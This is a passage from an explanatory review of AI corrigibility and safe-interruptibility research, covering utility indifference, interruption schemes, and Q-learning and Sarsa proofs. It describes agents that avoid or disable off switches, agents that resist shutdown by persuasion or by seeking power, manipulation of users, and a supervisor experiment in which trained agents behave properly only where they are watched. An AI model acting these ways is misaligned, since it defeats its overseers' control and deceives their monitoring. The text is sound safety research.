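Even with the right compensation, someone has to define $U_S$. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives the signal halfway through putting up a building. Dropping control of the machines at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built could keep it running for days after the order to stop.

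### Later versions and repairs

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same idea to any change of reward. Its example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to people with wristbands. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance indicates their age correctly two times in three. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification, and loses 1 if a human check, which happens 1% of the time, finds a mistake. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Giving wristbands only to guests who look old enough earns about 0.50 per guest, but giving them to everyone earns 0.99.

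To prevent this, the robot receives a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar:

$$C = (\text{best expected reward under the old goal}) - (\text{expected reward under the new goal})$$

This cancels any gain at the bar from how the robot behaves at the door. Only the penalties for mistakes then matter at the door. They average 1/200 per guest if the robot gives everyone a wristband, but 1/300 if it goes by appearance. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for the old reward before the change and for the new one afterwards.

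The agent still has no reason to preserve the correction, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest making the correction more stable by subtracting slightly less than the full expected reward under the new goal. In their example, if the robot keeps more than about a third of one percent of what it expects to earn at the bar, giving everyone a wristband becomes the better choice again.

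Armstrong and O'Rourke also find a use for the false belief that Soares and colleagues counted as a flaw. An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because its bets don't change its reward if the coin lands heads. Designers can use this to make an agent act as if an event were impossible, as long as the agent can't influence the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke leave full corrigibility to further research.

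Taylor's "causal indifference" of 2016, as Carey and Everitt (2023) describe it in *Human Control*, comes closer. The agent evaluates each action as if something outside its control had set the button to pressed or unpressed. It then gains nothing from the arm, because the coin is still fair when an outside force keeps the button unpressed. The agent also has a reason to prepare for a shutdown. If it gives both settings equal weight in the building-site example, machines that obey the signal are worth (9.9 + 0)/2 = 4.95, and machines that ignore it are worth (10 − 1,000)/2 = −495.

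Other repairs rely on further assumptions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents an agent that meets six conditions for corrigibility with the help of a penalty term. The result holds only if the agent's surroundings suit its incentive to avoid the penalty and the designers take some physical precautions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for modifying any goal, whereas the 2017 off-switch game model requires an agent that is already trying to satisfy a person's wishes.

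Causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot trained to maximize the time someone spends talking to it. The chatbot might shut down whenever the user asks, but the user may never ask if they don't realize that the conversations are bad for them. Carey and Everitt therefore require the agent to obey shutdown requests and also to ensure that the person makes one whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping. It must also always be possible to shut the agent down without harm, so that it can't protect itself by becoming indispensable.

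They prove that an agent that meets these requirements does no harm on balance, in expectation. However, a designer would need a way to recognize when carrying on would be worse for the person, which depends on that person's values. The requirements also permit some manipulation. In one of their examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

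## 2016: safe interruptibility defined

Utility indifference and the 2015 work on corrigibility adjusted what an agent values. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong instead studied how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning, without changing its rewards. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), explains that utility indifference was meant to make an agent indifferent to people changing its goals, while safe interruptibility was meant to make it indifferent to people changing its everyday behaviour.

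Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen the right reward, as in their warehouse robot example. Many failures in reinforcement learning come from a wrong reward. They mention a program that learned to pause Tetris forever so that it could not lose.

Newspapers described the paper as "Google's big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) call this description misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy; it is harder to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid the switch.

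### How the warehouse robot learns to stay inside

The robot earns 0.6 for sorting, 1 for a dry trip outside and nothing for a wet one. Suppose its estimate of a trip's value starts at the correct figure of 1 and, after each trip, moves a tenth of the way towards what the robot earned. It rains on the first trip and on every second trip after that.

The first shutdown lowers the estimate to 0.9, and the dry trip that follows raises it only to 0.91. After twelve trips the estimate is 0.66. The thirteenth trip, also wet, lowers it to 0.59. That is less than the robot earns by sorting, so a robot that acts greedily now stays inside. A few exploratory trips would not bring the robot back out, because the estimate would keep falling until it hovered around 0.5.

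The robot's owners don't consider the shutdowns part of the job, but the robot can't distinguish them from any other fact about the outdoors.

An obvious remedy is to delete the interrupted trips from the robot's experience. This would work in the warehouse, because the remaining trips all earn 1, as the wet trips would have. It fails when the operator tends to step in when things are going badly. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an example that Orseau and Armstrong cite, has an agent choose between a route worth 1/2 and a route worth 1/3 on average (ignoring discounting). The poorer route leads to one of two states, and someone interrupts the agent whenever it reaches the worse one. If the designer deletes those episodes, only the good outcomes remain and the route seems worth 2/3. The agent then chooses it and gets interrupted more often than before.

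A solution therefore has to produce agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", in the words of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents.

### Interruptions as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong's main idea is to interrupt the agent by changing its behaviour without altering what it observes. During the interruption, another policy chooses the agent's actions. The agent still sees the results of those actions, and its experience looks the same as if it had decided to act differently for a while.

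An operator who picks up the robot changes the result of the action "carry a box". Half the time this action now leads to no box and no reward, so its value falls to 0.5. Suppose that the operator instead sends a signal that makes the robot drive indoors by itself. The robot's experience then contains two separate actions. Carrying a box has earned 1 every time, and driving back empty has earned nothing. However often it rains, the value of carrying a box stays at 1. (Whether the robot also keeps a high value for going outside in the first place depends on its learning algorithm.)

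For this to work, the robot must be able to carry out the interruption with its own actions. The warehouse story, taken literally, doesn't meet this condition, because a person carries the robot in. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises a related objection, that the approach applies only if the agent and the shutdown signal are not part of the states the agent learns about. A game-playing program can meet this second condition more easily than a physical robot, because when a robot loses power, the world around it changes as well as its policy.

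In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the idea to anything that comes between the action an agent chooses and what it does. Their model covers an operator with a stop button, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, and a damaged motor that no longer responds properly. In each case they separate the policy the agent has learned from the resulting behaviour.

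### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, π^INT⟩:

- The *initiation function* I takes everything that has happened so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether an interruption should start. It might return 1 when the operator sends a particular signal, or when sensors detect that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, and 0 otherwise.
- The *interruption policy* π^INT chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. It might make the robot back away from the edge or stand still.
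- The number θ, which can change over time, is the probability that the agent obeys.

The *interruption operator* INT^θ combines these with the agent's base policy π to give the agent's actual behaviour. The probability of taking action a after history h is

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta\, I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + [1 - \theta\, I(h)]\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

For example, suppose the operator has sent the signal, so I = 1, and θ = 0.8. Under the interruption policy, the robot always drives indoors. Under the base policy, it carries a box with probability 0.95 and drives indoors with probability 0.05, as exploration. The robot therefore drives indoors with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 and carries a box with probability 0.19. If the operator sends no signal, I = 0 and the robot follows its base policy.

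Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is part of the agent, and that it is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it. The agent makes a new random draw at every step, so with θ = 0.8, a robot whose operator holds the button down for ten steps obeys throughout only 11% of the time. With θ = 0.99, it does so 90% of the time.

### Why the agent must sometimes disobey

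If θ were 1 and the operator interrupted the robot every time it rained, the robot would never carry a box in the rain. It would never learn what reward that earns, so it could not learn the best uninterrupted behaviour for wet days. The robot therefore has to ignore some interruptions while it learns, which means θ has to stay below 1 during that time.

The robot also has to keep ignoring some interruptions indefinitely, because a few early trials may mislead it. Suppose the chance of disobeying is 1/2 at the first interruption and then halves each time. The expected number of ignored interruptions is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the robot may never get a useful trial. If the chance falls more slowly, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and the robot will ignore infinitely many interruptions, although it will do so less and less often.

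The robot must also use some of these occasions to explore, so θ has to rise more slowly still. Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ = 1 − c/log t is one schedule that rises slowly enough, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores about one signal in 14 after a million steps. With c = 0.01, it ignores only about one in 1,400, but it learns much more slowly about the situations in which people interrupt it. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who use similar schedules for groups of agents, note that such slow rates guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. A faster rise should be enough in practice.

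θ must also approach 1 in the end. Without this condition, a designer could set θ to 0 for ever. The agent would ignore every signal, and would learn exactly what it would have learned without a button.

The scheme is therefore a poor emergency stop early in learning, when a person is most likely to need one. The designer can keep the risk small by choosing a small c or by training the agent where disobedience does no harm. Once the agent has stopped learning, it no longer needs to disobey. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to simulated drones that a pilot or a collision-avoidance system can take over, and sets θ to 1 in deployment.

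They also add a rule for handing control back, which the 2016 scheme lacks. In their simulations, drones were more likely to collide after regaining control. These drones rely on a memory of recent observations, and the results suggest that flying under someone else's control disturbed this memory. A network that kept track of interruptions had 74% fewer such collisions than a standard one. Interruptions can therefore impair an agent's later behaviour even when it has learned nothing wrong from them.

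### The definition

Safe interruptibility concerns what the agent would do if the interruptions stopped. Let μ be the environment and π^μ the best policy in it for an agent that nobody interrupts. By time t, the agent has built up a history $h_{<t}$ by following INT^θ(π), so this history includes the effects of all the interruptions so far. Now suppose that nobody ever interrupts it again. The loss from following the agent's base policy instead of the best policy is

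$$g_t = V_\mu^{\pi^\mu}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

where V is the expected discounted reward from time t onwards. The base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is a sequence of θ that approaches 1 and for which this loss vanishes with probability 1. "Every" includes the schemes of an operator who interrupts for no good reason, or who wants to teach the agent bad habits.

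The definition has a strong and a weak version, which differ in how the loss must vanish:

$$\text{Strong:}\quad \lim_{t \to \infty} g_t = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Weak:}\quad \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} g_k = 0$$

Suppose an agent's loss is 1 at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 at all other steps. In the first million steps there are 1,000 losses, an average of 0.001 per step, and the average keeps falling towards 0. This agent meets the weak version, but it fails the strong one because its loss never stops returning to 1.

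Both versions come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), which defined strong and weak *asymptotic optimality* for agents that nobody interrupts. Lattimore and Hutter needed the weak version because they proved that no policy meets the strong one in every computable deterministic environment, meaning every environment a program could simulate without randomness. In their proof, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives nothing, but in some environments a long unbroken run of the second action unlocks a reward of 1 forever. An agent that keeps trying long runs keeps losing reward in environments with nothing to unlock. If it eventually stops trying, there is an environment where the reward becomes available only after that. The weak version lets the agent keep trying, as long as it does so less and less often.

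Lattimore and Hutter considered only agents without randomness. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later found an agent that meets the strong version by exploring at random (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). The agent never stops exploring for good, even though its chance of exploring can shrink to zero. In ordinary Markov decision processes, much simpler exploration methods are enough.

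### Comparing both policies from the same history

The two values in $g_t$ start from the same history, so the best policy has to continue from wherever the interrupted agent has ended up. Orseau and Armstrong want a definition that also covers environments where some mistakes are permanent. A robot that has driven into a lake can't do as well as one that hasn't, whatever it has learned, so the fair comparison is with the best that any policy could do from there.

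Lattimore and Hutter had already accepted the odd result that an uninterrupted agent stuck in a "hell" state counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there. Similarly, if an interruption policy drives the robot into the lake, both values are 0 from then on, so the loss is 0 and the robot passes the test. The word "safe" in safe interruptibility refers to what the agent learns, so an agent can be safely interruptible even if the interruption itself is a disaster.

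Learning the best policy can also be dangerous when mistakes are permanent. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that an agent in a general environment can become asymptotically optimal only if it eventually tries every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Their own agent leaves exploration to one or more trusted mentors, human or software. It also hands control to a mentor when the reward it predicts falls below a fixed threshold. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as its best mentor at almost all times. This standard is weaker than optimality, but an agent can meet it without trying anything its mentors would avoid.

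### The two-state example

The aim of ordinary reinforcement learning is to earn as much reward as possible under the conditions the agent actually faces, including any interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong call the policy that does this *int-optimal*, and they use a small example to show that it is not safely interruptible.

The agent starts in state 1, with a discount factor of 0.5. Action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action a gives a reward of 1 again, but the operator interrupts the agent there, and an agent that obeys has to take action b, which gives no reward in that state.

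Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth 2. Always taking b in state 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now let the agent obey with probability θ = 0.5. If it takes a, it earns 1 at the first step and an average of 0.5 at the second, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if it earned 1 at every step after that, those steps would add only 0.5, for a total of 1.75. Later interruptions reduce this total, so always taking a is worth less than 1.75, and staying in state 1, which is worth 1.8, is better. The same holds for any higher θ.

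The exact value depends on where the agent goes from state 2. If both actions lead back to state 1, the value V of always taking a satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.5\,[(1 - \theta) + 0.5\,V]$$

which gives V = 2 − 2θ/3. The agent should then switch to b once θ passes 0.3:

| θ | Always take a | Always take b in state 1 | Better under interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.80 | a |
| 0.3 | 1.80 | 1.80 | Equal |
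| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.80 | b |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.80 | b |

Because θ has to approach 1, the int-optimal agent eventually settles in state 1. It never visits state 2 again, so nobody interrupts it. If the operator gave up the button at that point, the agent would keep earning 1.8 per step, while the best uninterrupted policy would earn 2 from the same state. Neither this loss of 0.2 per step nor its average shrinks over time, so the int-optimal policy fails even the weak version of the definition.

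The warehouse robot does the same when θ is above 0.8. With rain half the time, a trip outside is worth 1 − θ/2 on average, which is then less than the 0.6 for sorting. Both agents avoid interruption by staying away from the place where it happens. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to prefer states that avoid interruption an *adversarial state incentive*, and they use the same term for an agent that disables its off switch in advance. The int-optimal agent avoids state 2 because it gets more reward elsewhere, and it has no concept of an operator or wish to resist one.

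The policy of always taking action a satisfies the strong version for any θ, because it is the best uninterrupted policy and its loss is always 0. A designer who has already found such a policy can add the interruption operator to it. But Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to cover agents that keep learning in a changing environment, which have to find the best uninterrupted policy from experience that includes the interruptions.

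### What the agent gives up

A safely interruptible agent can get much less reward than one that adapts. In the exact version of the two-state example, with θ close to 1, the agent that always takes action a gets about 1.33, although 1.8 is available, because it keeps going back to state 2 and the operator keeps interrupting it. The warehouse owners want this behavior so that the robot fetches boxes on dry days, even if it wastes trips on wet ones. If it rained nine days out of ten, they might prefer a robot that learned to stay inside.

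Ignoring interruptions is also the wrong response when they are predictable. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that someone interrupts for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. If the agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, it has no reason to avoid starting a delicate job at 1.55. Its owners would want it to accept the interruption and prepare for it, which Orseau and Armstrong think may need a completely different solution. Similarly, Langlois and Everitt show that an agent trained to ignore changes to its actions will also fail to avoid damaging itself, because it values each action as if its body would always carry it out.

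The definition also sets no deadline. A robot could stay inside for ten years and still be safely interruptible if it eventually learned to go out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes this criticism, saying that the 2016 guarantee is asymptotic and specific to particular algorithms, so it gives no assurance about any given deployed agent.

People now often use "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. A trained agent that no longer learns could meet that standard if its developers built the controls well. The 2016 definition concerns only what an agent learns, so it does not require secure controls or reversible actions.

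## 2016: which learning algorithms are safely interruptible

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning finds the policy that would be best without interruptions, even if an operator keeps interrupting the agent while it learns, and that Sarsa can fail to find it. They then fixed this problem in Sarsa by changing one term of its update rule.

### Q-learning

The proof for Q-learning is short because most of it already existed. In the 1990s researchers showed that the Q-table converges to the correct values in a finite Markov decision process if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable pace, such as 1/n at an entry's nth update. It doesn't matter why the agent takes each action, because the new estimate consists of the reward and the value of the best action in the next state, and neither depends on what the agent does next.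 An operator who calls the robot indoors changes which entry the robot updates but doesn't make the update less accurate.

Interruptions can still deprive the agent of experience. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also require that the base policy's exploration fade out, so that the agent ends up greedy, and that the agent keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions. The table then becomes correct, and a greedy agent with a correct table acts optimally. The loss in the definition vanishes, so Q-learning meets the strong version.

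Before that point, a lack of experience can look much like a learned aversion. If the robot starts out valuing a box at 0 and the operator calls it inside on each of its first ten trips, it has no evidence that carrying boxes earns a reward. It has learned nothing false, but it may sort boxes indoors for a long time.

### Sarsa and its repair

In the two-state example from the definition, the agent can stay in state 1 for a reward of 0.9 or earn 1 by moving to state 2, where the operator makes it take the worthless action b. If both actions in state 2 lead back to state 1, the algorithms arrive at these values as θ approaches 1:

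| Action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| a in state 1 (move to state 2) | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| b in state 1 (stay) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| a in state 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| b in state 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Sarsa's figure of 1.45 is what an obedient agent would actually get by moving to state 2 once and then staying in state 1. Always staying in state 1 is worth 1.8, so the Sarsa agent never leaves it. Like the int-optimal agent, it therefore fails even the weak version of the definition.

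To complete the proof, Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa converges to these values because its average update is a contraction. Applying the update to two different tables multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, apart from an error that disappears as exploration fades. With γ = 0.5 and no error, a gap of 8 shrinks to at most 4, then 2, then 1. Every starting table therefore leads to the same final one, which contains the values of the interrupted behaviour.

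The repaired algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, uses this update:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a')\right]$$

The agent draws a′ from its base policy, even if the operator then makes it do something else. Without interruptions this is equivalent to ordinary Sarsa, so it converges to the same values.

Suppose the warehouse robot assigns a value of 0.9 to going out, 1 to carrying a box and 0 to driving back empty, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It goes out, and the operator immediately calls it back. Sarsa lowers the value of going out to 0.45. If the base policy carries a box 95% of the time, Safe-Sarsa leaves the value at 0.9 in 95% of cases and lowers it to 0.45 in the rest. Those drops come from the robot's own exploration, so Safe-Sarsa should keep Sarsa's advantage at the edge of a cliff, where an agent that allows for its own random steps learns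 to take the longer route.

### How quickly the agent can become obedient

Both positive results depend on the agent ignoring some interruptions so that it can explore. Orseau and Armstrong give two pairs of schedules that leave it enough chances. One uses n, the number of times the agent has visited its current state:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}}$$

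The other uses t, the total number of steps:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\log t}, \qquad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\log t}$$

The constants c and c′ are above 0 and at most 1.

With the square roots, ε and 1 − θ shrink slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every action, even in a state where the operator always interrupts. If that state has m actions, the agent tries one that is neither the operator's choice nor the highest-valued in the Q-table only if it ignores the signal (probability c′/√n), then explores (c/√n), and then happens to pick that action (1/m). The product is cc′/(mn). Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent tries the action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n^0.6, the product would shrink like 1/n^1.2, which has a finite sum, and the trials could stop for good.

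This is barely enough exploration. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, a million visits produce about seven such trials on average. Setting c′ = 0.01 makes the agent much more obedient but reduces the average to 0.07.

The logarithmic pair doesn't require the agent to count its visits to each state. It has to shrink more slowly because an agent may need to ignore the operator and explore for many steps in a row to reach a distant state. Even a high power of 1/log t still has an infinite sum, so the agent reaches every such state again and again. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores this share of the signals:

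| Visits to the state (n) or total steps (t) | Square-root schedule | Logarithmic schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 5% |

On the logarithmic schedule, the share of signals the robot ignores falls to 1% after about 10⁴³ steps. The square-root schedule depends on n, the number of visits to the current state, and lowers the share much faster when states recur often. But a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice. In that case n stays at 1, and with c′ = 1 the robot ignores every signal.

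These figures strengthen the objection that the guarantees hold only in the limit. Part of the answer is that interruptions do not bias Q-learning's updates, even at the first step, so the agent only has to gather enough experience. If the operator stopped the robot at random on only half of its visits to each state, the robot could also explore on the other half, and θ could be 1 from the start. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can in general rise faster while the guarantee still holds.

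### An agent for all deterministic computable environments

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to finite Markov decision processes in which the agent can reach any state from any other. Orseau and Armstrong call these assumptions strong and ask whether safe interruptibility is possible in much larger classes of environments.

Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI was an obvious candidate. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model of a very capable agent. However, AIXI is the best possible agent only by the standard of its own prior. As Ebtekar and Cohen explain, such an agent may never approach the true optimum if it believes that exploring would lose too much reward. If its prior made it think that leaving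 the first room would probably end all reward, it would stay there, never find out whether this was true, and so fail the definition even if nobody interrupted it.

Orseau and Armstrong instead used Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 agent, which is also uncomputable. It goes through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. Occasionally it takes random actions for log t steps in a row, which may reveal that its current model is wrong.

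In the original version, the agent starts these bursts with probability 1/t. θ would then have to rise as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t) to leave enough bursts uninterrupted, and the agent would still ignore 38% of signals after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of a burst to roughly 1/√t, so that θ can follow 1 − 1/log(t + 1) and the agent ignores only 7% of signals after the same number of steps. They also keep the agent from changing its model between bursts, which simplifies the proof.

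No observation can contradict the true environment, so the agent never rejects it and moves down the list only until it reaches that environment or stops earlier at another model. Suppose it stops at a wrong model and its policy keeps losing a noticeable amount of reward. Then following either the best policy for the true environment or the best policy for the wrong model would produce an observation that contradicts the wrong model within a fixed number of steps. The random bursts eventually grow longer than that, and infinitely many of them contain the right actions with no interruption, so the agent would have rejected the model. The rest of the proof shows that the bursts become rare enough for the average reward lost to them to approach zero. The agent therefore meets the weak version of the definition.

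"Infinitely many" tests can still be extremely rare. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, an operator interrupts it at every step, and only one particular sequence of ten actions would show that its model is wrong. After a million steps, the chance that such a test starts at any given step and succeeds is about 2 in a billion billion.

Cohen and colleagues' 2019 agent, which can also handle random environments, might offer a way to extend the 2016 result, but only if its exploration also still works when the agent is interrupted.

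### Does the result refute the argument for resistance?

Orseau and Armstrong offer this agent as a counterexample to the concern that a "superintelligent" agent may resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Their agent learns to behave optimally in a vast class of environments, but it does not try to stop an operator from repeatedly forcing it to follow a worse policy. They trace the concern about shutdown to Omohundro and Nick Bostrom.

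The example shows that an agent can learn and plan well without resisting interruption. It doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which concerns agents that maximize the reward they will actually get. The 2016 agent doesn't do this, because it chooses its actions as if nobody would ever override them. Omohundro had also made an exception for systems in which something explicitly counteracts the tendency to self-protection, as this agent's way of planning does.

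For the same reason, the result is compatible with a theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The theorem covers agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward, in a class of environments where they can tamper with their own reward or shut down. It shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions for corrigibility across the whole class. A designer who wants an agent to tolerate interruption therefore has to give up strict maximization of the reward the agent will actually receive, and the 2016 paper shows one way to do so.

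### The "big red button" and Yudkowsky's summary

The "big red button" in the newspaper reports came from the paper's abstract, where an operator presses it to stop a harmful sequence of actions. MIRI, with which Armstrong was affiliated, described the work more narrowly than the newspapers did, as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility.

In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) also objects to the press coverage and points out that the paper doesn't solve the general problem of an AI that tries to prevent people from switching it off. But he describes the method inaccurately, saying that after an interruption the agent updates as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The 2016 algorithms use the reward the agent actually receives and change only who chooses its actions.

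The difference affects what the agent can learn. Suppose the robot estimates the value of going out at 0.5, which is too low, and it goes out and gets called back. Under the update that Yudkowsky describes, the estimate stays at 0.5, because the robot acts as if its expectation had been right. Q-learning raises the estimate to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, because the robot has still reached a place where it could have carried a box.

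Yudkowsky's version is closer to the compensation in Armstrong's earlier work on utility indifference. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward can also cover a change of policy, but the agent then needs good estimates of the value of both policies, whereas Q-learning needs no corrective reward.

### Agents that foresee the switch

Yudkowsky mainly objects that interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it can't help with an AI that foresees being stopped before it has ever been stopped. This is a good objection to the update he describes, but it is weaker against the universal agent, which makes long plans and evaluates each one as if it would choose every action itself. That agent could predict the operator's signal without predicting that the signal would take away its control.

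An agent that plans this way may still have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. Ebtekar and Cohen consider an agent that maximizes reward on the assumption that nobody will ever send the shutdown signal, and so plans as if the button did nothing. Suppose it learns that its operator expects the button to work and would scrap a machine that kept running. It then predicts that after a press it would have to "play dead" or be scrapped. Either would reduce its reward, so it may try to persuade the operator not to press the button, or seek enough power that it would not have to pretend. A designer can remove the button's effect from the agent's plans, but the agent still learns what the operator believes about the button.

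Yudkowsky also argues that an advanced AI that knew about the code for interruptibility would have no reason to keep it. A Q-learning agent in a small grid can't represent its own code, let alone rewrite it, so the 2016 proofs don't cover an agent that could rewrite itself.

### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume that the agent can always return to every state. Orseau and Armstrong's example of a useful interruption starts when a robot is on the verge of a cliff. For Q-learning to satisfy their theorem, the robot has to try every action in that position infinitely often, including driving over the edge, and someone has to put it back each time. Interruptions can't prevent this, because the schedules make the robot ignore some of them so that it can explore.

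The universal agent doesn't need this assumption, but its exploration is no safer. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that if an agent explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment, any event will eventually either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so limited that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

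Cohen and colleagues respond by setting a weaker goal than optimality. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent of 2026 also relies on mentors, and it is designed to be cautious in unfamiliar situations. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward as low as −L as possible. Long experience of good rewards leads it to treat familiar situations as safe. In a new kind of situation it can't rule out −L, so its predicted value drops and a mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent never does anything that fits a given simple description of a catastrophe unless a mentor does it first. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may miss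 achievements beyond its mentors.

Unlike the 2016 agent, such an agent never has to disobey to learn, because it only has to match its mentors. But the handover depends on the agent's prediction. An operator who wants to stop it for some other reason still needs a button. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these safeguards, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop it.

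### When someone modifies the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt let the executed action depend on the agent's entire policy as well as its current state. This covers the case of a supervisor who inspects a neural network and lets it continue only if it looks safe. They then worked out which policies several common learning methods would end up with.

Q-learning ignores any such modification, for the same reason it ignores interruptions, provided the agent still tries every action in every state often enough. Whether Sarsa does so depends on which next action its update uses. "Virtual Sarsa", which is another name for Safe-Sarsa, draws the action from the agent's own policy and also ignores modifications. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually taken. It accounts for modifications in later states but ignores them in the current one, and for some problems it has no stable solution.

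Orseau and Armstrong had asked whether policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's policy directly without relying on a table of action values, could be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists one of them, policy gradient, among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes become so after a simple change. Langlois and Everitt give a clearer answer for evolution strategies and other black-box methods, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. A policy's total reward includes every effect of the modifications, so these methods find policies that avoid or exploit them. Their update has no next-action term to replace, so the repair for Sarsa doesn't work for them.

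Langlois and Everitt show that the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't explain which algorithms ignore modifications. Virtual Sarsa and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but only Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications.

They demonstrated the differences in a small test with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other place. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. All 100 training runs of each method produced the same policy:

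| Method | Usual choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

(The averages follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance. An agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would get 1.8.)

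Evolution strategies earn the most reward because they produce an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor is looking. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because the supervisor catches them every time and can see that something is wrong with the reward. This is a stronger argument for safe interruptibility than the warehouse example, where the reward was correct and the owners' only concern was getting their boxes, because it shows that an agent that ignores oversight doesn't learn to deceive the supervisor.

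### Ignoring interruptions or preparing for them

The same indifference can make an agent careless. In Langlois and Everitt's version of two gridworld tests, agents whose learning methods led them to leave an off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later moves erratic, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

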